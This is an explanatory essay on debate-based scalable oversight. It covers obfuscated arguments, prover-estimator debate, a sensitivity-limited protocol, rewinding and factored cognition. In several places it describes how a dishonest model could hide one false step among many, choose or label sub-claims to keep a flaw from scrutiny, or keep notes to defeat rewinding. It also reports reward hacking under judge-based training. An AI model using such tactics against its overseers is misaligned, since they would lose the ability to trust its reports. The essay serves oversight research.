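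The reply was that weak forms of the problem probably occur often. A proposer asked for the best plan may offer the best it has found so far, knowing that more work would turn up a better one. The challenger can win most such cases if it has more time, so the overseer can vary the time each side gets and see whether the answer changes. This doesn't work with prime factors, because a challenger may have found no more after a year of searching than after a minute. The open question is whether extra time helps so little only in problems with some special structure that a debate could exploit.

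Barnes and Christiano give a reason to expect trouble well beyond mathematics. Experts are often right to be 90% confident about something, but they can rarely write out an argument for it in which a lay person can verify every step. They may rely on long experience or on concepts that the lay person lacks. AI models have the same difficulty. In the AXRP interview, Barnes considered a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. The model could claim that the rule worked on each half of the training data and invite the challenger to dispute either half. But neither debater remembers how the rule did on each example, so if the claim is false, neither can locate the error.

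This also means that an overseer who protects herself by rejecting long arguments may miss much of what a model knows, because there may be no short argument for it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flawed steps would not change the conclusion. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

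The evidence from people is suggestive at best. Barnes said on AXRP that the team had not shown the effect in a robust experiment. They had written several obfuscated arguments and judged from reading them that a debater could get good at producing them with practice. She could sometimes sense that an argument in mechanics was needlessly complicated, but in quantum physics she would have had no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A reader of the original post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically and that models might be better than people at this strategy.

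Experiments with language models have not settled the matter. In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still described ways of avoiding obfuscated arguments as an area of active research, and Buhl and colleagues listed as an open question whether such arguments emerge in practice as the theory predicts. Most earlier experiments had used reading-comprehension questions and shallow debates, which leave little room to hide an error.

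Some results from 2026 are encouraging for debate in general. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares two ways of training a model on mathematics problems with a language model as the judge. When a single model trained for the judge's approval, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training through debate reduced this problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested debates about code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped weak judges more than a lone adviser did, but only if the judge was capable enough. However, debate could improve results on average even if the error was impossible to find in a minority of debates. The problems in both experiments also had known answers, so the experiments may have included few such debates.

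The experiment closest to the question failed for a different reason. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (one to eight billion parameters) on prover-estimator debate, which was designed as a defence against obfuscation. One model broke claims about a long text into sub-claims, and another estimated how likely each was to be true. With the smallest model, the estimates' accuracy stayed at about 60%, with no clear improvement. In a sample debate from a larger model, the sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimated probabilities stayed near 50% even though the model had access to the text.

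Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, as well as to the size of the models. A proposer that can't write a relevant sub-claim can't hide an error in a good one, so the result is weak evidence about obfuscation. They did not measure obfuscation, and their debates were too shallow for it to appear. To test for it directly, they recommend that researchers plant flaws in deep trees once the models have learned to play the game.

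## Rules that reject fragile decompositions

An obfuscated argument works because one false step among hundreds is enough to make the conclusion wrong. If it took many false steps, a challenger would have a good chance of finding one by picking a step at random. Two recent debate protocols therefore require the proposer to offer a stable decomposition, one whose conclusion does not change when a few sub-claims are wrong.

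### Votes among 99 papers

Li and colleagues explain stability with an example about published papers. Suppose the training report depends on a statistical assumption, and all parties agree that the assumption is justified if most of the 99 papers about it are correct and support it. Each sub-claim is that one particular paper is correct and supports the assumption, and at least 50 of these sub-claims must be true.

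The model labels 66 of the sub-claims true. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 sub-claims are true, so at least 17 of the model's 66 must be false. A random pick from the 66 is therefore false at least 17/66 of the time, or about 26%. Ten random picks include a false one about 95% of the time.

If the model labels exactly 50 as true, a single error among them overturns the majority. Checking one of the 50 at random may find the error only 2% of the time, and the official would have to check all 50 papers to be sure.

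A rule that every sub-claim must be true has the same weakness. If one of 99 sub-claims is false, checking one at random finds it about 1% of the time.

Li and colleagues think judges should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step and would fail if one judgement changed. Researchers who combine many studies into a single estimate run a similar check by dropping each study in turn to see whether the result changes.

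### Putting odds on every sub-claim

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol that they developed with Georgios Piliouras. The challenger no longer has to say which sub-claim is false. It only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true, so its role has the name "estimator". A debate goes as follows:

1. The proposer answers the main question, and the estimator gives the probability that the main claim is true.
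2. The proposer breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each. A probability can depend on whether the earlier sub-claims are true.
4. The proposer picks the sub-claim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The two repeat steps 2 to 4 until they reach a leaf, and the judge decides whether it is true.

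In each round, the judge compares the estimator's new probabilities with the probability it gave for the claim above. If the estimator gave a claim 90% but its figures for the sub-claims imply 40%, it has contradicted itself. The proposer gains if it correctly said which way the estimate was off, loses if it said the opposite, and gets nothing if it said "about right". The gain grows with the size of the error, and the estimator loses whatever the proposer gains. At the leaf, the judge compares the last estimate with her own verdict in the same way.

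The stakes more than double each round, so one late success can outweigh all the earlier losses. The proposer also earns a small opening reward if its answer agrees with the estimator's first probability, so an honest proposer can earn something even when the estimator is honest too.

In the earnings estimate with a hundred steps, one step is wrong and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that the conclusion is false and still give the first step a 99% chance of being true. It can then judge each later step on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, which leaves the last step at 0%. These probabilities are consistent with each other and express exactly what the estimator knows.

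Now the proposer must point to an error. Suppose it claims that the 99% estimate for the first step is too low. If the step is true, the estimate was off by 0.01, and the proposer gains 0.01 of the stake. If the step is false, the proposer loses 0.99 of the stake. The step is true 99 times in 100, so the average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. A proposer that knows no more than the estimator about where the flaw is cannot expect to profit from hiding it.

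The general proof shows that, for any proposer, there is an estimator whose probabilities the proposer can't tell from the truth on average, and that this estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the proposer. But nobody can run the proof's construction, because it corrects the estimator's probabilities whenever the proposer could distinguish them from the truth, and each correction requires the true answers. Training would have to find such an estimator some other way. The proof's bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 4^*q*, where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each split. This factor is 256 for four sub-claims and about 4 × 10⁵⁹ for 99.

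### Why an honest proposer needs a stable argument

Suppose all hundred steps are right, but the estimator is dishonest. It assigns a probability of 37% to the conclusion and 99% to each step. Since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, the judge finds no contradiction. The honest proposer can object only to an error of one percentage point in some step. If that step splits into a hundred more, the estimator can assign 99.99% to each of those, and the error shrinks to a hundredth of a point. The estimator therefore receives almost no penalty for understating the conclusion's probability by 63 points.

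In a stable argument, small errors in the sub-claims cause only small errors in the main claim. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, an estimator that gives every sub-claim 90% should give the main claim about 95%, so an error of ten points in the sub-claims causes an error of only five in the main claim. An estimator that is badly wrong about the main claim must therefore be even more wrong about some sub-claim or contradict itself, and the proposer can follow the growing error down to a leaf.

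If the proposer has no stable argument, the protocol still gives it no reason to lie, but an honest proposer receives too little reward for the official to tell it from a dishonest one. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

The proof also assumes that an honest proposer knows the right answers to its own sub-claims and that the estimator knows what the proposer knows. A reader of their post asked what would happen if only the proposer knew where the flaw was. Irving replied that the proposer and estimator would be the same model or similar ones, and that the estimator could also look at the proposer's reasoning or context. He said the guarantee would fail if the proposer were a stronger model.

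Another reader raised the problem of biased judges. If people tend to believe claims with a positive tone, a proposer that both writes the sub-claims and picks the branch can steer every debate towards a leaf the judge will get wrong. Irving answered that such a bias could also mislead an overseer who had time to check the whole tree. His answer attributes the error to the judgements, but the official can still be misled.

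### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on the post but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem. She also found the original paper's title, which mentions avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

Jacob Pfau, one of Buhl's co-authors, asked why. He wrote that under the new protocol, obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, and that he expected this to be significant news to most people who knew about the problem. He wondered whether Barnes's concern was that the proof only shows that a suitable estimator exists.

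Barnes answered that she had always considered obfuscated arguments a completeness problem, since an overseer could already get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She said the hard part was telling honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and she did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original post with Christiano.

In the prime-number example from Barnes and Christiano's post, the honest debater must prove that its fast test works. The proof fails if any step is wrong, so a stability rule rejects it along with the dishonest argument about factors. Yet debaters who understand the mathematics could quickly tell whether a lemma in the proof was wrong, while no one can quickly tell which range contains a factor. Barnes wanted a protocol that could distinguish between these two arguments.

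Irving agreed with her original comment. He said most experiments since 2018 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and that his team hoped to run more debates with people and build data sets to look for them. Barnes asked for well-trained judges and a high standard of success, such as very reliable answers, rather than a statistically significant improvement over a baseline.

She is right about the official's position, but the protocol still improves on rejecting every long report, because it lets her keep a long report that is stable.

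### A number for fragility

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 measures fragility directly, using fractional block sensitivity. This measure comes from query complexity, the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm must read. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) traces it to work from 2013 and 2016, and traces a closely related measure to Scott Aaronson in 2008.

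The proposer answers "true" or "false" to each sub-claim. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims for which reversing every answer would flip the conclusion. When the model marks 66 of the 99 papers as supporting the assumption, the sub-claims about any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block.

Now give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of zero or more. For every sub-claim, the weights of the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible:

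max Σ *w*(*B*), where Σ *w*(*B*) over the blocks containing *i* is at most 1, for every sub-claim *i*

In the example, the weight can be spread evenly over all sets of 17 of the 66 papers. Each paper is in 17/66 of those sets, so a total weight of *W* puts 17*W*/66 on each paper. This cannot exceed 1, so *W* can be as high as 66/17, or about 3.9.

To confirm that no other choice does better, there is a matching problem, called the dual linear program, which puts weights on the sub-claims instead of the blocks. Each sub-claim *i* gets a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more, and every sensitive block must contain a total of at least 1. The aim is to use as little weight as possible:

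min Σ *t*ᵢ, where Σ *t*ᵢ over the sub-claims in *B* is at least 1, for every sensitive block *B*

If each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 have a weight of 0, the total is again 66/17. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so its weight is at least 1. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) explains that the two problems always have the same optimum, so the answer is exactly 66/17.

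If the model says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1. The sensitivity is then 50. The same calculation works for other rules:

| Rule | Proposer's answers | Fewest false answers that could flip the conclusion | Chance that a random pick finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 | All 99 true | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
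| Majority of 99 | 66 true | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| Majority of 99 | 50 true | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| All 99 must be true | All 99 true | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| All 4 must be true | All 4 true | 1 | 25% | 4 |
| Either of 2 is enough | Both true | 2 | 100% | 1 |

Sensitivity depends on the proposer's answers as well as on the rule. If the rule is that all 99 sub-claims must be true, and the proposer answers that the main claim is false because of one particular sub-claim, the sensitivity is only 1 and the challenger knows which sub-claim to check.

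### One round of the protocol

Before the debate, the parties agree on an aggregation rule, on the number of rounds and on a limit for the sensitivity, which could be 4. A round on the statistical assumption then goes like this:

1. The proposer lists the 99 sub-claims and marks 66 of them true. If the rule did not turn these answers into the conclusion it is defending, it would lose at once.
2. The challenger solves the dual program and gets 3.9, which is under the limit. If the proposer had marked only 50 true, the sensitivity would be 50 and it would lose here.
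3. The challenger draws a sub-claim at random, using the dual weights as odds. Each of the 66 papers has a chance of 1 in 66, and the other 33 have none. Suppose it draws paper 41.
4. "Paper 41 is correct and supports the assumption" becomes the main claim of the next round.

After the last round, the judge checks one leaf. The proposer wins if its answer there matches hers.

An honest proposer with a stable tree always wins, because its answers are right at every level and the judge confirms the last one.

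Now suppose the proposer's main claim is false. Correcting all of its wrong answers to sub-claims would make the rule give the right conclusion, which is the opposite of the proposer's. The wrongly answered sub-claims therefore form a sensitive block, so their dual weights add up to at least 1. If the limit on sensitivity is ρ, the weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ. The random draw therefore lands on a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

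When it does, the proposer must defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies one level down. With *d* levels, there is a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d* that the proposer loses early or the debate ends at a leaf where the proposer is wrong.

If every claim in a tree splits into 99 sub-claims, three levels of splitting produce 99³ = 970,299 leaves. With a limit of 66/17, one debate has at least a (17/66)³ chance, or about 1 in 59, of catching a false main claim. The official can repeat the debate, since an honest proposer never loses. Over 174 debates, checking one leaf in each, she has at least a 95% chance of catching a false main claim.

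The challenger does not need to know which sub-claim is false. It works only from the rule and the proposer's answers, so it can do this however well the proposer has hidden the error. When the rule is simple, an ordinary computer program could act as the challenger. Using a program would also remove one of the worries about a debate between two copies of a model, that the challenger might choose to stay silent about the comparison group.

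Passing the sensitivity test does not always save work. The training report has four sub-claims, all of which must be true, so its sensitivity is 4 and it passes a limit of 4. But if claims keep splitting this way for five levels, the tree has 4⁵, or 1,024, leaves and the guarantee is 1 in 1,024, so the official would do as well by picking a leaf at random. She gains when a claim has many more sub-claims than its sensitivity, as with the 99 papers.

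The proof also treats the judge's verdict on a leaf as correct by definition. If the official unpredictably misjudged one leaf in a hundred, an honest proposer would lose at least one of the 174 debates about 83% of the time. The official could instead reject a report only if it lost noticeably more than 1% of its debates, but she would need many more debates to tell the difference.

### How the two protocols differ

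| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the second model does | Gives a probability for every sub-claim | Tests the sensitivity and draws a sub-claim at random |
| Who picks the branch | The proposer | The challenger, by weighted lottery |
| What happens to lies | They don't pay on average over many questions | Each false claim has a known chance of exposure |
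| Type of equilibrium | Stackelberg, with the proposer moving first | Dominant strategy |

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. For every dishonest proposer, some estimator wins, but which one may depend on the proposer in complicated ways. A dominant strategy, by contrast, is best whatever the opponent does. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is dominant for the proposer, and following the rules is dominant for the challenger.

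The average guarantee suits a developer who trains a model on thousands of questions and can accept a small share of wrong answers. It is less reassuring to an official who wants to know about one particular report. The developer also needs many debates in training, because the proved difference in reward between an honest and a dishonest proposer is small and shrinks as the question gets longer.

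Li and colleagues argue that training towards a dominant strategy is much more stable in practice, but their paper is purely theoretical, so this is still a prediction. Guan and Hou's small models failed to learn the estimator's role, which is at least a reason to prefer a challenger that has nothing to learn.

### Why no protocol of this kind does better

Li and colleagues also proved that their protocol is close to the best possible. In the simplest case, with one level, suppose 66 papers support the assumption and the official plans to check one of them, with whatever odds she likes. The 17 papers she is least likely to check have a combined probability of at most 17/66. If exactly those 17 were false, the assumption would be unjustified, but she would notice at most 26% of the time.

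The full proof extends this to a tree with *d* levels and to an overseer who chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. It gives her the whole tree, an honest challenger, and permission to question the proposer as much as she likes. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and she wants the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − δ whether the claim is true or false, the number of leaves she must check is at least

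(1 − 2δ) × ρ^*d*.

To catch a false claim 90% of the time in the tree of 970,299 leaves, a protocol must check at least 47 leaves. This protocol needs 134 debates, so a better one would still require at least about a third of the work. Its number of checks would also grow at least as fast with the depth of the tree.

The result applies when the overseer and the challenger can ask what a person would say about a leaf but know nothing about how the person reaches that answer. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a similar limit for a single prover. If a computation can query a random function, no general method lets a prover convince a verifier of the computation's output with a short proof, even if they exchange many messages.

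These limits may be avoidable if the answers follow a known pattern, because one answer then carries information about the others. Chen and colleagues designed a protocol for answers that come from a low-degree polynomial. The verifier needs only one answer, however fragile the computation is. They see the protocol as a step towards others that would work for any source of answers that a simple machine-learning model can learn. It is unknown whether the official's judgement about comparison groups follows such a pattern.

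The bound also does not cover a challenger that already knows from its own experience where the flaw is. In the 2018 debates, such a challenger could go straight to the false leaf. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the proposer. Barnes similarly asks for a protocol that detects when the debaters could have found a flaw.

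### Drawing the sub-claims without a challenger

If the challenger only chooses at random, the overseer might do it herself. But a lone proposer could adapt its answers to her questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this. Because the overseer controls the computer the model runs on, she can save the model's state just after it has worked out all its answers and restore that state before each question. The model, much like the earlier copy of a debater in cross-examination, then can't remember what she has already asked.

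Like Chen and colleagues' spot checks, this method requires that the conclusion stay the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers change. The overseer checks a number of answers proportional to 1/ε. The tree does not have to be stable at every level, but someone has to write the whole computation as a fixed procedure beforehand, whereas in Li and colleagues' protocol the proposer can invent the sub-claims as it goes.

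Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with the image classifier that was the judge in the 2018 digit experiment, on computations that put up to 67 million questions to it. The verifier used a median of about 76 questions, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a wrong result. Checking was faster than running the computation only when the computation involved more than about seven million questions. At 67 million, checking took an eighth of the time. The classifier stood in for a person, for whom the number of questions would matter far more than the computing time.

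The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes anywhere the rewinding does not erase. An agent with access to the internet or shared files could easily do so.

### True claims with fragile arguments

All these methods reject true claims whose only supporting arguments are fragile. Barnes pointed out that prover-estimator debate excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be right. A debate is unnecessary when a computer can check every step, as it did for the Navier–Stokes proof, so the loss is greater for long arguments whose steps only people can judge, such as the earnings estimate with a hundred adjustments.

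Sometimes the proposer can make its argument less fragile by claiming less. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, the model can't defend the claim that most of them do, but it could defend the claim that at least 40 do. Eleven of its 50 answers would then have to be false to flip the conclusion, and the sensitivity would fall from 50 to 50/11, or about 4.5. The official would have to decide whether the weaker claim was enough.

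Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects a conclusion against scattered mistakes, but it doesn't make a single false step easier to find. Suppose the official asks 99 people about each of the hundred steps. To hide one false step, the proposer must misreport at least 50 of the 9,900 answers. A random pick might then find a misreported answer only 0.5% of the time, compared with 1% when there was one answer per step.

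Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that redundancy can make an argument stable, using a majority-vote method that goes back to John von Neumann. Their proof requires many independent pieces of evidence for each claim that a person judges, and the number needed grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. With three independent pieces, each right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time, but if all three come from the same flawed survey, the majority is right no more often than a single piece. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a judge can tell if three pieces of evidence are independent.

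Looking for different arguments may be more promising. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. The model could support its report with five estimates, each from different records and a different comparison group, and claim that the programme raised earnings if at least three of them are sound. If it claims that all five are sound, the sensitivity is 5/3, and checking one at random exposes a false conclusion at least 60% of the time.

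How easy a shared flaw is to find depends on how the sub-claims are worded. If each sub-claim is that an estimate is sound, a flaw shared by all five makes every sub-claim false and is easy to find. If each is only that an estimate is positive, all five could be true and the conclusion still wrong, as in LaLonde's data, where similar estimates from different methods failed the placebo tests. The sensitivity is 5/3 either way, because it measures how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims under the agreed rule, not whether the rule is right.

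Mathematicians have a more general way to restate a calculation. They encode it so that one wrong step causes errors in many places. Guan and colleagues use such a code inside their protocol. Irving called it a silly way to make arguments stable for a debate. The encoding produces plenty of independent evidence, but that evidence is about encoded quantities whose values the proposer may have no practical way to know. The theory therefore requires an honest proposer to know the answers to its own sub-claims.

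Some knowledge may have no stable argument that a person can follow. Barnes mentions a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing a translation. Pfau proposed a test using a question that sounds simpler, whether a certain textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking its steps wouldn't reveal the dishonesty. The honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that would look like.

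## Who should choose the decomposition

A stability rule lets an overseer reject a fragile decomposition, but someone still has to supply one that passes. Supplying and using a decomposition involves four powers, which different parties can hold:

- Naming the sub-claims. In the training report, the model listed four.
- Fixing the aggregation rule. Here, all four sub-claims must be true.
- Selecting the branch to examine. The challenger picked the comparison group.
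- Deciding when a leaf is small enough. The official stopped at earlier earnings, because she could compare two averages in a table.

A dishonest model may need only one of these powers to hide a bad comparison group. If it had to list the comparison group among the sub-claims, it could propose a rule under which any three sub-claims are enough to establish the main claim. If someone else set the rule, it could direct the official to the branch on data cleaning. If someone else chose the branch, it could stop at "the groups were similar" and leave her to judge that from a table of ages.

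| Method | Names the sub-claims | Fixes the rule | Selects the branch | Decides the leaf size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate that narrows step by step | Proposer | Usually the proposer | Challenger | Judge, or a limit on rounds |
| Halving a program | Proposer, at fixed midpoints | The program | Challenger | The program |
| Prover-estimator debate | Proposer | Fixed beforehand | Proposer | Fixed number of rounds |
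| Li and colleagues' protocol | Proposer | Agreed beforehand | Weighted lottery | Fixed number of rounds |
| Prover-verifier game | Prover | Nobody states one | Nobody | Prover, guided by its scores |
| Pricing sub-questions | Either party, or a researcher | Each party's own estimates | A formula | Whoever writes the question |
| Market making | Trader | Overseer's own judgement | Trader | Trader |
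| Probing for contradictions | Overseer | Logic and probability | Search program | Overseer |
| Joint search for the crux | Both models | Nobody states one | Both models | Both models |

### Cutting and choosing

Two children can divide a cake fairly if one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. The cutter expects to get the smaller piece, so she does best to cut equal pieces. This works even if the children don't trust each other and no adult measures the cake.

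Debate applies the same idea to claims. The proposer divides its claim, and an able challenger chooses a part that is false.

Letting the challenger choose which subclaim to dispute protects it only if it can tell which one is flawed. In an obfuscated argument it can't, so it has to guess. The proposer doesn't know where the flaw is either, but it wins whenever the challenger guesses wrong.

Even a fairly good challenger can fail to find the false leaf in a deep tree. Suppose each false claim has exactly one false sub-claim, and the challenger picks it 90% of the time. Over five levels, it reaches the false leaf with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it picks correctly half the time, the probability is 3%.

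Prover-estimator debate resembles a different kind of fair division. One way for two business partners to separate is for one to name a price for half the business and the other to choose whether to buy or sell at that price. Similarly, the estimator names a probability, and the proposer says whether it is too high or too low. The partner who names the price doesn't need to know everything about the business, as long as the other partner knows no more. The scheme becomes unfair if the other partner knows about a hidden debt. Likewise, the estimator loses its protection against a much stronger proposer.

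Neither scheme helps if the proposer leaves the crux off the list, because the other party can choose only from the claims on it.

### The model that gave the answer

The best reason to let the model name the sub-claims is that it has information about how it got its answer. An official who divided the report herself might ask about age and schooling because the records include them. The model might instead name earlier earnings because its estimate depends far more on them.

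The model is also well placed to search for a decomposition that meets the overseer's rules. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that an honest proposer needs only one stable decomposition, even if most alternatives are fragile. Since the proposer loses on average with a fragile decomposition, training should encourage it to find and use the stable one.

The main objection is that a strategic model can choose a list of sub-claims that protects a false answer. Letting someone else choose does not fully solve this, because how the model describes a sub-claim can affect whether anyone examines it.

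This can happen without any intent to deceive, as a system for answering questions about the annual reports of Bangladesh's central bank shows. In *CLAIR-Fin* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026), a planning model turns each question into at most eight claims and labels each one by type, such as an exact number or a cause. A fixed rule then scores the evidence for each claim, and two models argue about any claim that scores below 0.75.

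The score depends on the label. An exact number found only in a table scores 0.55, so the models debate it. A claim about a cause scores exactly 0.75 if a single passage of prose supports it, so they don't debate it. Faria and colleagues acknowledge that exaggerated causal claims are therefore the errors least likely to reach the challenger, although a later check still compares the drafted sentence with the passage. If the planning model fails to produce a list, the system treats the whole question as one causal claim, which may then get less scrutiny than a proper list would have.

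"The programme raised earnings" is a causal claim. Under this rule, one sentence in the report could keep it out of the debate. A strategic planner could also label any claim causal to protect it from debate, so a rule for selecting branches should not depend on labels that the proposer assigns.

### The overseer

If the official names the sub-claims, she has no reason to leave out the comparison group, and she can list her own doubt first. But she may lack the concepts to divide the subject well; for example, she won't ask for a placebo test if she has never heard of one.

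An overseer who chooses the decomposition resembles a person relying on factored cognition, the idea that people or models can solve a hard task by splitting it into small sub-questions and answering each without seeing the rest of the work. In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (Demski, 2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguishes two versions of this idea. In the strong version, a person can answer any question directly or break it into sub-questions and combine the answers. In the weak version, a suitable tree of sub-questions exists and a person can check each part of it, but someone else may have to find it. The overseer relies on the strong version. Debate can work with only the weak version, but it needs models that can find the tree.

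The research organisation Ought (2020) tested factored cognition on human participants, using Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim, true or not, with a small tree of sub-claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the claim.

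The judges never saw the review. Each judge saw one step at a time and estimated either how likely the main claim was if all its sub-claims were true, or how likely a sub-claim was given the quotations. If the judges found any step unlikely, that counted as rejecting the main claim.

Without an argument to read, judges did no better than guessing. With two levels of argument, they sorted 34 of the 49 claims correctly, or 69%. They accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also only ten of the 24 true ones. Even this result is fragile, because Ought chose the thresholds after seeing the judgements, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%.

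The mistakes are more informative than the totals. The researchers looked closely at one setting where nine false claims got through, and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political message.

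This was a fault in the aggregation rule, since the sub-claims did not add up to the main claim. The second expert could not say so, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review.

Small leaves caused other mistakes. One review called a film's characters "kids" and "brats", which made them sound like high-school students. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, but the evidence was too spread out to fit easily into a short quotation.

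The experts' mistakes also contributed to eight of the 12 rejections of true claims in that closer look. An honest person who knows the subject can therefore lose by dividing a claim clumsily. The experts had read the reviews, so an official who had to divide a claim on an unfamiliar subject would probably do worse.

#### When language models do the small steps

Language models have since completed much longer tasks through isolated steps when someone supplied the decomposition. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

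The researchers used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every attempt at a move. Each call included only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

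Voting is powerful when the steps are this small. Suppose the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its wrong answers are all the same. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If the model is wrong once in a thousand attempts, it has almost no chance of completing the puzzle without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%.

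This shows how well an overseer's decomposition can work once she has found a good one. But Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps and wrote the strategy into every prompt, and they describe how to discover good decompositions automatically as an open question. Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one, so it can't correct a mistake the model usually makes.

Fact-checking is closer to the official's task, and the results there are mixed. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) collected 399 complicated claims posted on Twitter during breaking news. A language model split them into 1,169 sub-claims, which the researchers reviewed. People then labelled each sub-claim and marked the sentences in news articles that supported the label.

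Splitting a claim helped another model judge it only when each sub-claim came with its own evidence. When the researchers repeated all the evidence after every sub-claim, splitting did not help and often made the judgements worse. Akhter and colleagues saw no improvement in two other collections of claims either. Mistakes about the sub-claims mattered too, but wrongly labelling a sub-claim "unverified" harmed the final verdict less than a confident wrong answer did.

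So the official would probably gain little by reading the whole report four times, once for each sub-claim. She needs to see the table of earlier earnings next to the claim about the comparison group. Someone has to match the evidence to the claim, and people did this matching in the successful version of the experiment.

She also has to decide how far to split. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that sometimes didn't split a statement with several parts, then accepted it on evidence for only some of them. But *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that earlier studies found no consistent gain from splitting further across checkers of different strength. In its own experiments, a checker's confidence closely tracked its accuracy, whatever the size of the sub-claims, and the paper proposes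 using that confidence to decide how finely to split.

That is a reason to let the overseer decide when a leaf is small enough, even if the model names the sub-claims. But confidence can mislead people. On average, Ought's judges gave most claims more than a 50% chance of being true, including those the experts had written to be false.

### An opposing model

A challenger has a reason to look for whatever the proposer left out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes how this could work for a large change to a program:

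1. One model writes the code. Another says that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The first model traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The second disputes one step, where the function calls a library (code that someone else wrote).
4. The first cites the library's documentation.
5. The second replies that the company's live system runs a different version of the library.

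The judge only has to look up the version. The model that wrote the code might never have listed the version as a sub-claim, because it may have taken it for granted.

Demski argues that a debate of this kind doesn't need a full tree behind it. He assumes that a bad proposal always has a defeater, an explanation that would show a person why it is bad. A bad defeater has a defeater too, and so on. If this is true, the models can simply take turns objecting to each other.

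In Demski's example, a person has found $100, and one model suggests buying a kitten. A second model objects that the person may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts, and the second concedes.

The judge scores each reply as it comes, assuming that nothing will defeat it. A model earns one point for a convincing defeater, and the other model loses two. A model that concedes loses no more points. If we ignore later rounds, a convincing but false reply is worth making only if the opponent has less than a 50% chance of answering it. For the training report, the challenger could go straight to the comparison group, and nobody would have to list the other three sub-claims.

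Doing without a tree may limit which problems the method can handle. In an ordinary debate, the judge can accept the sub-claims that the challenger didn't dispute. Demski doesn't want her to rely on that during training, when the models may not be honest yet. The judge instead assesses each statement on its merits, so the method may handle only problems in NP, where she can check the proposal herself once the objections have kept her from being misled.

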